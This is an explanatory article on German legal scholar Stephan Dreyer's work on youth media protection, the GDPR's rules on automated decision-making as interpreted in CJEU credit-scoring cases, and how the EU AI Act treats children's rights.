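# Stephan Dreyer on the regulation of algorithms and AI in German and EU law

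## Dreyer's background in German youth media protection, 2002 to 2018

Stephan Dreyer is a German legal scholar who works on media law and media governance, especially the rules that protect children online. He is a senior researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut in Hamburg, where he and Claudia Lampert head the research group Growing Up in Digital Media Environments. He studied law at the University of Hamburg, specialising in information and communication law, and has been on the institute's research staff since 2002, according to its profile page *Dr. Stephan Dreyer* (last updated September 2026).

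Dreyer came to the field more or less by accident. In a Hans-Bredow-Institut podcast, he recalled that as a student he had applied for a job administering the institute's computers. Wolfgang Schulz, the institute's director, learned that he was studying law and hired him as a legal assistant instead. Schulz later supervised his doctorate and has remained a co-author.

In *Zwischen KI-Regelwerk und Regelungslücke*, an article on AI systems in children's lives, Dreyer (2026) identifies four sets of rules as especially important, three of which are EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online intermediaries, including platforms and search engines. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's general law on AI systems and models, which Dreyer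 classes as product safety law.

The fourth is the much older Youth Media Protection State Treaty of 2002 (*Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, JMStV), an agreement between the sixteen German states on content harmful to minors in broadcasting and online. It entered into force in April 2003, and the present version dates from 1 December 2025. The regulatory model Dreyer later proposed for chatbots comes from this treaty.

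### How regulated self-regulation works

Regulated self-regulation is a form of co-regulation in which a law sets the goals, recognised industry bodies apply them, and a public authority supervises those bodies. In German youth media protection, that authority is the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM). It has ten expert members. The state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting, choose eight, and the states' youth protection authorities choose the other two. No employee of a broadcaster or an online media company may sit on it.

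The states set the outer limits themselves. The *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (2002), in its current version, sorts harmful content into three classes. Some content is unlawful even for adults, such as incitement to hatred, the glorification of war and child sexual abuse material. Other pornography, along with content that could obviously do serious harm to minors' development, may appear online only if access is restricted to adults. The third class is legal but could impair a child's development, and providers must ensure that children of the affected ages do not normally come across it. The age thresholds are 6, 12, 16 and 18. A company can comply by using a technical barrier, by adding an age label that filter software can read, or by showing the material only after 10 p.m. if it is unsuitable for under-16s and only after 11 p.m. if it is unsuitable for any minor.

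The states left open the judgement that decides most cases. No clause specifies how much violence, or what kind, impairs a twelve-year-old. Assessors may also consider lasting features of a service besides its content, including contact functions, gambling-like mechanisms and design that encourages excessive use.

A company can place that judgement in the hands of an industry body by joining one. For online media the main body is the FSM (Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Multimedia-Diensteanbieter), which dates from 1997 and has had state recognition since 2005, according to the FSM's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder für einen „Medienstaatsvertrag“* (2019). The KJM must recognise a body that meets the treaty's conditions:

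- Its examiners are independent and expert, and some come from social groups concerned with youth protection.
- Many companies, and not just one or two, supply its resources.
- Its criteria for decisions are fit to protect minors effectively.
- It has rules of procedure that cover sanctions and allow for a review of its decisions.
- It hears the company before deciding and gives written reasons.
- It runs a complaints office.

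Day to day, the FSM checks whether its members comply and follows up complaints against them. It also judges whether the age-verification systems and filter programs that companies submit are good enough, and sends the KJM each decision with reasons. The KJM needs the agreement of the recognised bodies to set the criteria for age verification, but only has to consult them on the criteria for filter programs. When jugendschutz.net, the states' joint monitoring office, finds a possible breach by an FSM member, it notifies the FSM first, and the FSM has a week to open a case.

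The KJM has less power over FSM members than over non-members. If it suspects a member of a breach, it must first put the case to the FSM, unless the content is of a kind that is unlawful even for adults. It may then act against the company only if the FSM's decision, or its failure to decide, oversteps the legal limits of its margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), the range within which a decision stands even if the reviewer would have decided differently. The treaty has no list of what counts as overstepping, but German administrative lawyers usually look for wrong facts, misread legal terms, procedural errors or irrelevant considerations. The same threshold applies when the KJM wants the FSM to withdraw a decision, or wants to annul the FSM's approval of a filter program or an age check. The KJM has three months to annul an approval.

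Suppose an FSM member streams an unrated series around the clock as suitable from age 12, and the KJM thinks age 16 would be right. The KJM must accept the lower rating if the FSM's examiners watched the series, heard the company and gave tenable reasons for their decision. It can intervene if they skipped half the episodes. Against a company outside the FSM, the KJM could have acted at once, with a fine of up to €500,000.

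Television works much the same way, provided that the broadcaster submitted the programme to its body before transmission and followed the body's instructions.

The KJM's heaviest sanction was to revoke the FSM's recognition, in full or in part, if the FSM's decisions as a whole departed from the treaty. Every member would then lose the protection. The states' official explanation, the *Amtliche Begründung zum Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, presents this power as a counterweight to the self-regulation bodies' freedom to act on their own responsibility. They must stay within the media authorities' guidelines and can lose recognition if minors are not effectively protected.

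### The thesis on deciding without knowing

Nomos published Dreyer's doctoral thesis, *Entscheidungen unter Ungewissheit im Jugendmedienschutz* ("Decisions under uncertainty in youth media protection"), in 2018. One of its subjects is, in effect, why an authority should have to accept a decision it would not have made itself. In his abstract, which appeared in a round-up of new dissertations (Dreyer, Engelke and colleagues, 2019, *Dissertationsübersicht*), Dreyer starts from the general problem that people often have to make legal decisions without the knowledge they need. Youth protection is a clear case, because German legislators decided whether and how to restrict violent or pornographic content without certain knowledge of how it influences a child's development. Dreyer traces this lack of knowledge through each level of the system and examines how much discretion the decision-maker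 has there and how they should use it.

Legislators have the most room. They may act on a forecast, within constitutional limits on both sides: a restriction must not be excessive, and protection must not fall below a minimum. They can also decline to decide, or pass a law as an experiment and evaluate it later. The current treaty has a clause of this kind, which obliges the states to evaluate the newest rules, including those for operating systems, after three years. Or they can hand the uncertainty on, by writing an open term such as "impair the development" into the law and letting someone else fill it in. Dreyer sees an advantage in this where the people further down are closer to the matter and can respond faster to new research, new technology or social change. (The EU legislature later did something comparable in the AI Act, by leaving technical detail to standards bodies.)

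An authority such as the KJM has less freedom. German courts review administrative decisions in full by default, and an authority has a margin of assessment only where the law grants one. Dreyer examines the conditions for granting one, including a constitutional reason, a more demanding procedure and a duty to give reasons. Whether the KJM has such a margin was disputed well before he finished. The article *Zum Beurteilungsspielraum der KJM bei der Bewertung von Jugendmedienschutzfragen* (2010) treated the question as open until the courts settled it, disputing the impression given by an earlier piece that it was already closed. The current treaty mentions a margin of assessment only for the recognised bodies, so the discretion of these private bodies has a clearer basis in the text than that of the public authority above them.

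The self-regulatory bodies decide closest to the individual case. Like the authorities, they can draw on research, their own earlier decisions and their expertise to predict how a film or website may affect minors, and then weigh the interests involved. Dreyer concedes that this does not remove the uncertainty. The bodies' own statutes and the media authorities' guidelines limit their discretion, which in turn limits what the KJM may do.

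The result is a typology that sorts decisions by the kind of ignorance involved and sets out the discretion and standards that go with each. One kind is not knowing what current research establishes about media effects. Another is not knowing how a particular film will affect children who have yet to see it. A third is not knowing how companies will react to a rule, or whether parents will apply it at home. More studies would help with the first kind but do little for the third.

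This is a good argument for leaving ratings to a specialised body. But if nobody can establish that a rating is right, the case for trusting the FSM depends on who its examiners are and how they proceed, so the KJM's power to police procedure matters a great deal. For the same reason, it is hard to find out whether the model protects children any better than an alternative would.

### MIRACLE and machine-readable age labels

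On the open internet, software has to apply age ratings, so the ratings must be in a form that software can read. According to an earlier profile by the Hans-Bredow-Institut, *Stephan Dreyer* (2024), Dreyer chaired a task force on machine-readable labels in the CEO Coalition, a European industry initiative, from 2011 to 2014. He then coordinated the pilot project MIRACLE (Machine-readable and Interoperable Age Classification Labels in Europe) from 2014 to 2016.

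According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, boxes in shops had long carried printed age labels, but hardly anyone used digital ones, largely because EU countries classify media in so many different ways. MIRACLE did not change the national ratings. Its partners, led by the institute and partly funded by the European Commission, developed a shared data format for them, as the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Data Model for Interoperable Age Classification Labels Developed* reports. A website operator stores the age rating in a small file on its server. A filter program on the child's device reads the file, compares the rating with the age that the parents have entered, and opens or blocks the page.

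Under German law, a company that gives its content such a label for a suitable filter program has met its duty for content that could impair development. The *Label Generator* page of JusProg, the association behind a German filter program, lists YouTube, the news site bild.de and almost all German private television broadcasters among the label's users. JusProg is an interested party, and the number of labelled sites doesn't show how many families run the filter.

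The institute credits MIRACLE with showing that interoperable labels are technically feasible, consumer-friendly and good for the EU's single market. The claim of feasibility is the easiest to accept because a working format exists. German legislators have gone further in the current treaty, which requires app stores built into operating systems that children commonly use to give each app an age rating that the operating system can read. The rating must come from an automated system recognised by the KJM. Once a parent has set an age, only apps that match it will run, unless someone unlocks them individually. These duties apply a year after the KJM designates the operating systems, or up to three years for systems already in production. It is unclear whether MIRACLE influenced the clause, but both use machine-readable labels, which have the same main limitation in each case: they suit content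 that does not change after it is rated.

Dreyer has continued this technical work. Most recently, he and three co-authors compared methods for checking or estimating users' ages online in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026).

### Offices, and an objection to the model

Dreyer works within the model he recommends. He is legal spokesperson of the FSM's complaints committee and of its expert commission. He chairs the board of trustees of the FSF, the self-regulatory body for television. At the USK, its counterpart for computer games, he sits on the advisory board as a legal expert, chairs the appeals committee and reviews online content as a youth protection expert. He also sits on the advisory board of klicksafe, the German Safer Internet Centre. He therefore knows first-hand how these bodies reach their decisions, and he has a stake in their reputation.

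He has also assessed and advised on the system as a scholar. Schulz, Brunn, Dreyer and colleagues (2007), *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems*, evaluated the whole system. Dreyer (2011), *Entwicklungspfade für ein netzwerkgerechtes Jugendmedienschutzrecht*, is a working paper on reforming it for a networked world. He and Schulz, his former supervisor, commented on a reform draft in Dreyer and Schulz (2022), *Diskussionsentwurf zur Novellierung des Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrages (JMStV)*.

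That evaluation addressed the serious objection that membership is voluntary, so a body has no one to regulate if companies do not join. In the treaty's early years, companies with substantial online offerings were very reluctant to do so. Brunn and colleagues replied that the concept had proved itself, but said it could work only if the industry had sufficient incentives.

The main incentive to join is that members are protected from the KJM. Smaller incentives are that online companies with fewer than 50 employees can let the FSM act as their youth protection officer instead of appointing one, and that the KJM must tell any company it accuses of a breach about the option of membership.

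The reply works for a company that expects the KJM to take action against it, but much less well for one that does not. The DSA has made this problem worse because the treaty no longer applies to online intermediaries wherever the DSA does. A large social network now has less reason to worry about action by the KJM, so it gains less from joining the FSM.

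## Automated decisions and the right to an explanation under the GDPR, from 2018

In April 2018, a month before the GDPR became applicable, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung published a legal study of automated decision-making, the use of software to evaluate people and to make or prepare decisions about them. In *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, Dreyer and Schulz (2018) asked how far the new regulation could protect individuals, groups and society from the risks of such systems. They concluded that it gives individuals some protection, but against only a few systems, and does very little for groups or society. The English edition, *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* (Dreyer and Schulz, 2019), followed in January 2019.

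There was no case law on the regulation yet, so they worked from its text and legal commentaries, and warned that authorities and courts would have to settle many points. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on two of them, both in cases about credit scores.

A credit score is a useful test of their reading. Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan. The bank buys her credit score from an agency whose software has calculated how likely she is to repay. A clerk sees that the score is low and turns her down. The clerk is free to overrule the score but has never done so.

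### The conditions and exceptions in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It is worded as an individual right, but Dreyer and Schulz read it as a prohibition because the following paragraphs list exceptions and set conditions for the systems they permit. The EU's earlier data protection directive contained a similar rule, which hardly ever mattered in practice.

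The prohibition applies only if three conditions are met. One is that the software uses personal data, so a system that works only with anonymised data is outside the GDPR. The loan applicant's case meets this condition because the agency scores her on her own record.

The decision must also have a serious enough effect. In the study's view, refusing a loan has no legal effect, because the applicant had no right to the loan and her legal position doesn't change. But a refusal can still have a similarly significant effect, as can a higher price or stricter terms. The study proposes considering how much is at stake, economically or practically, and how long the effect lasts. It also points out a weakness in judging each decision separately. If many systems each treat the same person slightly worse than other people, no single decision may reach the threshold, although together they do her real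 harm.

The remaining condition is that the decision is solely automated, which depends on the clerk's role. Article 22 does not cover systems that only recommend a decision if a human makes the final one. That human must have a real opportunity to decide differently, so the clerk's involvement would not count if the bank's computer blocked every applicant with a low score. But this clerk can overrule the score, even though they don't. On the study's reading, the refusal is probably a human decision, and Article 22 does not apply to the bank. It does not apply to the agency either, because the agency only processes the data for the bank's decision.

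Dreyer and Schulz saw this as a defect, writing that the rule could hardly cover all the situations in which people adopt a machine's recommendation without questioning it. Data protection law alone can't fix this, because liability rules, for example, may make it rational for a clerk to follow the score.

Even a solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's recitals, its non-binding explanatory introduction, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical case for Article 22, but the contract exception may allow it. The authors worried that a company which drafts its own contracts could also write the need for automation into them. They wanted companies to justify that need in a way outsiders could follow, and rejected the view that a shared wish for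 a quick deal was enough. They expected consent to be the most important exception in practice. This exception turns the prohibition into a rule that automated decisions are allowed if the customer agrees, and she may have no real alternative.

Where a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Dreyer and Schulz consider this a central protection for individuals, provided that the reviewer has the authority to change the result and can see the factors behind it. The person is entitled to a new decision, though it may be no better for her. Some lawyers would limit the review to unusual cases. Dreyer and Schulz object that a person required to give grounds would have to show why her case was unusual without knowing how the system had treated it.

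### What the SCHUFA ruling changed

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case very like this example, as the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22. According to the judgment, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

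The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that this argument would leave her without protection. If SCHUFA made no decision, it had no duty to explain the logic. The lender might have that duty, but only SCHUFA had the information.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court interpreted "decision" broadly and accepted the argument about the gap in protection. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it, as Dreyer and Schulz had done.

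In the example, the agency now falls under Article 22 because the bank follows its score almost every time. The score therefore counts as the decision, even though the clerk is free to overrule it. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

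After the ruling, the study's claim that systems which merely prepare a decision fall outside the rule no longer holds, at least where one company supplies a score and another relies heavily on it. The credit agency might still fall outside the rule if a clerk weighed the score against payslips and a long banking history, but an applicant can hardly prove how the clerk works. The ruling is less clear about a bank that calculates scores for its own staff to use. Hamburg's data protection authority interpreted the ruling broadly on the day it was issued and, according to DataGuidance's news item *Hamburg*, compared AI systems that prepare decisions with credit agencies.

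The exceptions remained as wide as before. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises this kind of scoring, the law firm Michalsons reports. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score but not its creation.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law that the Parliament and the Council had to approve. The proposed text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would remove much of the check on necessity that Dreyer and Schulz wanted.

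### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

If Article 22 applies, the company must tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require this before or around the time the company obtains the data. Article 15 lets people ask for it later. On the study's reading of the example, the bank would not have to give the applicant any of this information, because the clerk's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22.

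Lawyers disagreed about what "logic involved" means. Some thought companies had to disclose source code, others that they could use only explainable systems, and still others that an abstract description of methods and criteria was enough. Dreyer and Schulz looked for a middle course. Companies have a legally protected interest in secrecy, and an average recipient must be able to understand the information, which rules out a page of equations. But a description that is too vague is not meaningful either.

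The best-known sceptics were Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, who argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the GDPR grants only a limited right to be informed. In their view, an explanation of a particular decision appears as a safeguard only in the recitals, which are not legally binding, and Articles 13 and 14 can only concern how the system works in general because they apply before there is a decision to explain. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words.

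Dreyer and Schulz agreed that Article 15 did not entitle anyone to reasons for a decision. But they thought that, because people use the right of access after their data has been processed, the company had to explain the model with reference to the individual case, including how much each factor counted, and not just describe it in general terms. The agency would have to tell the applicant that two missed payments had lowered her score considerably, but it would not have to justify giving missed payments so much weight.

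They contrasted this with German public authorities, which must generally give reasons for written decisions. That duty comes from the rule of law, not from data protection. A private bank may even decide irrationally, as long as it complies with anti-discrimination law.

The dispute reached the CJEU in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an operator turned down a customer because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had done enough. A court in Vienna then appointed an expert, who said that the customer needed the data used, the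 mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The CJEU chose a less technical standard. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Providing a complex formula alone does not meet that standard, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The purpose is to let the person "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

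In the judgment, the CJEU describes this as a genuine right to an explanation, so the claim in the title of the 2017 article no longer holds. Dreyer and Schulz came closer to the court's position, because they had expected an explanation of the individual case in terms a layperson could follow, and the court did not require companies to justify their choice of weights.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for cases in which a human actually makes the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system professionally) bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. High-risk systems are subject to the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, and they include most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers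 that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

So the applicant could ask for an explanation even if the clerk had thought hard about her case. It is less clear whom she should ask if the agency runs the software and the bank makes the decision using a score it buys, because Article 86 seems to be written for cases where one organisation does both. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so Article 15 of the GDPR takes precedence.

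### Discrimination that no single case reveals

None of this answers the study's main objection. *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), the authors' English summary, states it in the subtitle "Safeguarding individual rights, but forgetting society". Suppose the agency's model uses address along with other data (German law forbids scores based on address data alone), and people from one district fail twice as often as equally reliable people from elsewhere. Even if each of them received an accurate explanation of her own score, none would learn about the pattern, because it appears only when someone compares many decisions.

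The expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case had asked for something of this kind, a list of scores produced under the same rule during the six months before and after the customer's own. The aim was to let the customer check the information about herself, but the list might also have shown how the model treated other people.

A company can look for such patterns in its data protection impact assessment, the advance check of risks that the GDPR requires for these systems, but the results stay internal. Data protection authorities can inspect programs and databases without having to keep things simple for laypeople. They may look at discrimination against a group, because it violates the rights of many individuals. They have no enforcement powers against harms to society that do not infringe anyone's data protection rights, for instance when most lenders adopt the same model and the same people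 are refused loans everywhere. Dreyer and Schulz also doubted whether the authorities had enough staff to put real pressure on companies.

They therefore discussed tools inside and outside data protection law. The table applies the main ones to the credit score.

| Tool | Use for a credit score | Drawback the authors concede |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct under the GDPR | Agencies adopt binding rules on scoring, and an accredited body monitors them | Self-regulation often needs a state framework to be effective |
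| Wider duty to assess impacts | Authorities demand an assessment even where a clerk decides | Possibly disproportionate for small companies |
| Confidential expert review | Independent experts inspect data and code under a duty of secrecy | The public learns of the findings only indirectly |
| Black-box testing | Testers submit invented applicants and compare their scores | Hard to scale, and it is unclear who pays |
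| Competition and consumer law | Rivals or consumer associations take the agency to court | Claimants usually see only individual cases |
| Antitrust law | Authorities act against a dominant supplier of scoring software | The relevant market is hard to define |

They also suggested that national legislators could rule out consent to the use of sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, in automated decisions. They admitted that this would not stop discrimination through other data that correlate with the sensitive data.

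The codes of conduct are another form of regulated self-regulation, the model Dreyer knew from youth media protection. They could include commitments that go beyond the GDPR, such as access for outside evaluators, but only if the industry agreed to them. Black-box testing suits the district example better. Testers could change only the address and see whether the score changed, without seeing the code. They would need an interface to do this, and the authors thought the law would have to require the agency to provide one.

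They noted in 2018 that German competition law had no class action. The law has since moved in the direction they discussed, and consumer associations have been able to sue companies for redress on behalf of many consumers at once since October 2023. An association must still find the discrimination before it can sue over it.

### The limits of transparency

Dreyer has a long-standing research interest in regulation through information duties and its limits. The study breaks the mechanism into steps, following work by David Weil and colleagues on disclosure policies. The information has to be available, and the person has to notice and understand it. She then has to judge what it means for her by her own values, and will change her behaviour only if she thinks it matters enough.

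The loan applicant could drop out at any step. She may skip the notice because she is filling in a long form, or read it and sign anyway because she needs the money. Dreyer and Schulz cite behavioural economics research on limited attention and poor foresight, and add that people may have no alternative in a market with few suppliers. They conclude that transparency does not automatically help people to exercise their rights, and that this problem is even greater for consent. They base this argument on general research and had no data on how people respond to notices about automated decisions.

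The CJEU's standard for explanations helps mainly with understanding. It also applies after the decision, when an applicant who has been refused has a reason to read carefully, so it may work better than a notice in the application form. Duties to label AI-generated content or to disclose how a platform ranks posts lack this advantage, because they depend on users paying attention when nothing has gone wrong.

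The authors were more optimistic about disclosure to experts, who understand the material and have a reason to study it. But the GDPR gives researchers and other independent experts no right to inspect a system, and the explanations it requires are too simple to let them evaluate one.

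## The AI Act and the rights of children, 2021 to 2026

The GDPR regulates automated decisions partly by giving rights to the person affected. The AI Act puts most of its duties on the company that builds the system, which must do much of the work before the system goes on sale. Dreyer's *The AI Act, its Relation to Children's Rights in Digital Environments* (2025) examines what this means for children. He wrote the legal report for Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, a German children's charity, and the German original appeared in October 2025, according to the HBI's *Expert Opinion on Children's Rights and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). He concludes that companies must take children's rights into account, but that this duty is hard to find in the Act, which relies on a method poorly suited to it.

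The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. This law, which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, postponed the Act's main duties and altered several provisions that Dreyer discusses.

### Risk classes and the product safety model

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. The duties it imposes depend mainly on what a system is for. General-purpose models, which companies can build into many different products, have separate rules.

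| Class | Example from a child's life | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | An app that exploits a child's age to manipulate them, causing significant harm | Nobody may market or use it |
| High-risk systems | Software that looks for cheating in exams | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
| Limited-risk systems | A chatbot that helps with homework | Telling users that it is AI and marking its output |
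| General-purpose models | The language model behind the chatbot | Technical documentation and a summary of the training data, with further duties for models that pose a systemic risk |
| Other systems | A computer opponent in a game | No specific duties, only voluntary codes |

Most duties for high-risk AI systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. This approach comes from EU product safety law, in which legislators set general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and the manufacturer checks its product against them before selling it.

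Dreyer mainly argues that this method transfers only partly to harms that nobody can touch or measure. A toymaker can pull on a doll's eye with a fixed force to see whether it comes off, and a loose eye could choke a small child in any home. Harm to a child's privacy or education has no comparable threshold and depends on who uses the system and what they do with the result. Manufacturers traditionally haven't had to assess how their products affect other people's fundamental rights. AI providers now have to do so using vague criteria, often for systems whose inner workings they don't fully understand.

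Dreyer's argument is convincing, though he puts it strongly when he says such risks do not naturally lend themselves to systematic assessment. He also recommends developing a method to assess them and points to existing models, including UNICEF's. It is possible to describe how a system affects children's rights, but harder to decide when the remaining risk is "acceptable", as Article 9 requires.

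He also criticises the risk classes as too rigid. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk purposes, but only within the eight areas it already covers. Dreyer says that addressing the risks of self-care apps, fitness apps and conversational assistants for people in distress would require a change to the Act itself.

The Digital Omnibus supports this point, since legislators had to amend the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also shows that such a change can be quick, as they adopted the whole package less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The ban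 has applied since 2 December 2026.

### How children's rights enter the Act

Dreyer finds no explicit mention of children's rights in the AI Act's binding articles. The Act covers them indirectly through Article 1, which includes among its aims a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter. Article 24 of the Charter gives children a right to protection and care and to have their views considered. It also makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions relating to children, including those of private institutions. Lawyers interpret Article 24 in light of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A provider's assessment of risks to fundamental rights is therefore incomplete if it leaves out children's rights.

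The recitals, which are not binding, support this reading. Recital 48, which concerns the classification of high-risk systems, says that children have specific rights under the Charter and the Convention.

The Act repeatedly uses the phrase "health, safety or fundamental rights", or something close to it. Dreyer lists about 25 tasks that involve assessing effects on these. Providers need to do this when they manage risks, check training data or write instructions for use. The Commission needs to do it when it changes the list of high-risk uses, and supervisory authorities when they investigate a system. Each task is an opportunity to consider children, but the Act gives few criteria for doing so.

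Article 5 protects children more directly. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Dreyer points out that the Convention also protects children from less serious exploitation, and suggests that interpreting the article in light of children's rights could narrow the gap. That may help in borderline cases, but the harm must still be significant. If a learning app pressures a ten-year-old into spending €5, consumer law is a more promising remedy.

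Dreyer calls children's rights "invisible" in the AI Act because a product developer who reads only the binding articles may never learn that these rights apply. Earlier drafts were clearer, but during the final negotiations legislators deleted several references to children or replaced them with general terms such as "vulnerable groups".

Dreyer overstates the loss of references to children when he cites the draft version of Article 9 as an example, because part of it survived in a different form. Article 9(9), as reproduced by the Dresden data protection firm DATUREX, requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether the intended use is likely to adversely affect minors. Dreyer's criticism still holds for the earlier stage, when a provider decides whether its system is high-risk at all, because Article 9(9) applies only to the risk management of high-risk systems.

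### Exam-monitoring software, step by step

Suppose a company sells schools a program that monitors pupils through their webcams during online exams. The program flags a 15-year-old because she keeps looking away from the screen, and her teacher has to decide whether she cheated.

The Act would ban the program if it tried to infer from her face that she was nervous, because Article 5 prohibits emotion recognition in education except for medical or safety reasons. Without that function, the program comes under Annex III, which includes software for monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. It is enough that the provider intends the program for this purpose.

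The company may still try to use the exception in Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares a human assessment. The company could argue that its program only flags pupils and the teacher decides, just as the bank in the credit score example could argue that its clerk decides.

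Dreyer replies that Article 24 of the Charter requires a stricter standard for minors. A provider has more leeway if the system monitors adults in vocational training. Monitoring and evaluation affect so many of a child's rights that, in his view, providers must normally classify such systems as high-risk. He applies the same reasoning to systems that assess children in asylum procedures.

The Act offers a firmer basis for the same result in exam monitoring. The exception never applies to a system on the list that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their behaviour using personal data. A program that rates a pupil's movements as suspicious very probably does this, which would make it high-risk whatever the pupil's age. Dreyer's stricter standard matters more for systems that do not evaluate individuals.

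The provider makes this classification itself. If it decides that the exception applies, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration but deleted the field in which the provider had to summarise its reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but a parent or a children's charity can no longer look up why the provider considered the risk insignificant.

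If the program is high-risk, the company must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. For most systems in Annex III, including this one, no outside body takes part. The company checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, declares that the program complies and attaches the CE mark. In German youth media protection, independent examiners at the FSM act as intermediaries between the company and the state. Under the AI Act, the first outside check may come only after the program is in use, from a market surveillance authority. When Dreyer wrote, the German government intended to give this role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), but ministries were still discussing a draft of the implementing law.

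Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies develop and the EU lists in its Official Journal, strengthen the company's position. Under Article 40, a system that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The English edition of the report places this rule in Article 41. A standard could specify how to test whether the program flags pupils with darker skin more often, but a standard for deciding whether filming a child throughout an exam is in her best interests would be much harder to write. Dreyer reports that other scholars doubt whether standards bodies have the expertise and democratic legitimacy to settle such questions.

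The standards are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the Digital Omnibus gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission's guidelines on classification were due by February 2026 but were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July.

Article 27 requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. A state school would therefore have to consider its own pupils and procedure for suspected cheating. This partly answers the objection that a manufacturer can't foresee the context. But the school may know little about how the program works, and Article 27 doesn't mention children's rights.

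None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the date for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A program on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider may keep selling new copies of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If state schools count as public authorities, a child who started secondary school in 2026 could sit four years of exams under an older program before its provider had to comply.

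### Why a talking doll usually escapes

A doll that chats with a four-year-old will usually stay out of the high-risk class, even though it may seem more worrying than exam software. AI in toys can be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Dreyer explains that it qualifies only if it is a safety component, and software that makes conversation normally isn't one. The toy must also be of a kind that requires an assessment by an outside body. A purely digital game doesn't count as a toy under the 2009 Toy Safety Directive.

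The Digital Omnibus clarifies that AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or convenience is not a safety component. AI is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. This arguably covers a doll whose faulty answers encourage a child to do something dangerous, but it would not cover a doll that works as intended and makes the child emotionally dependent on it.

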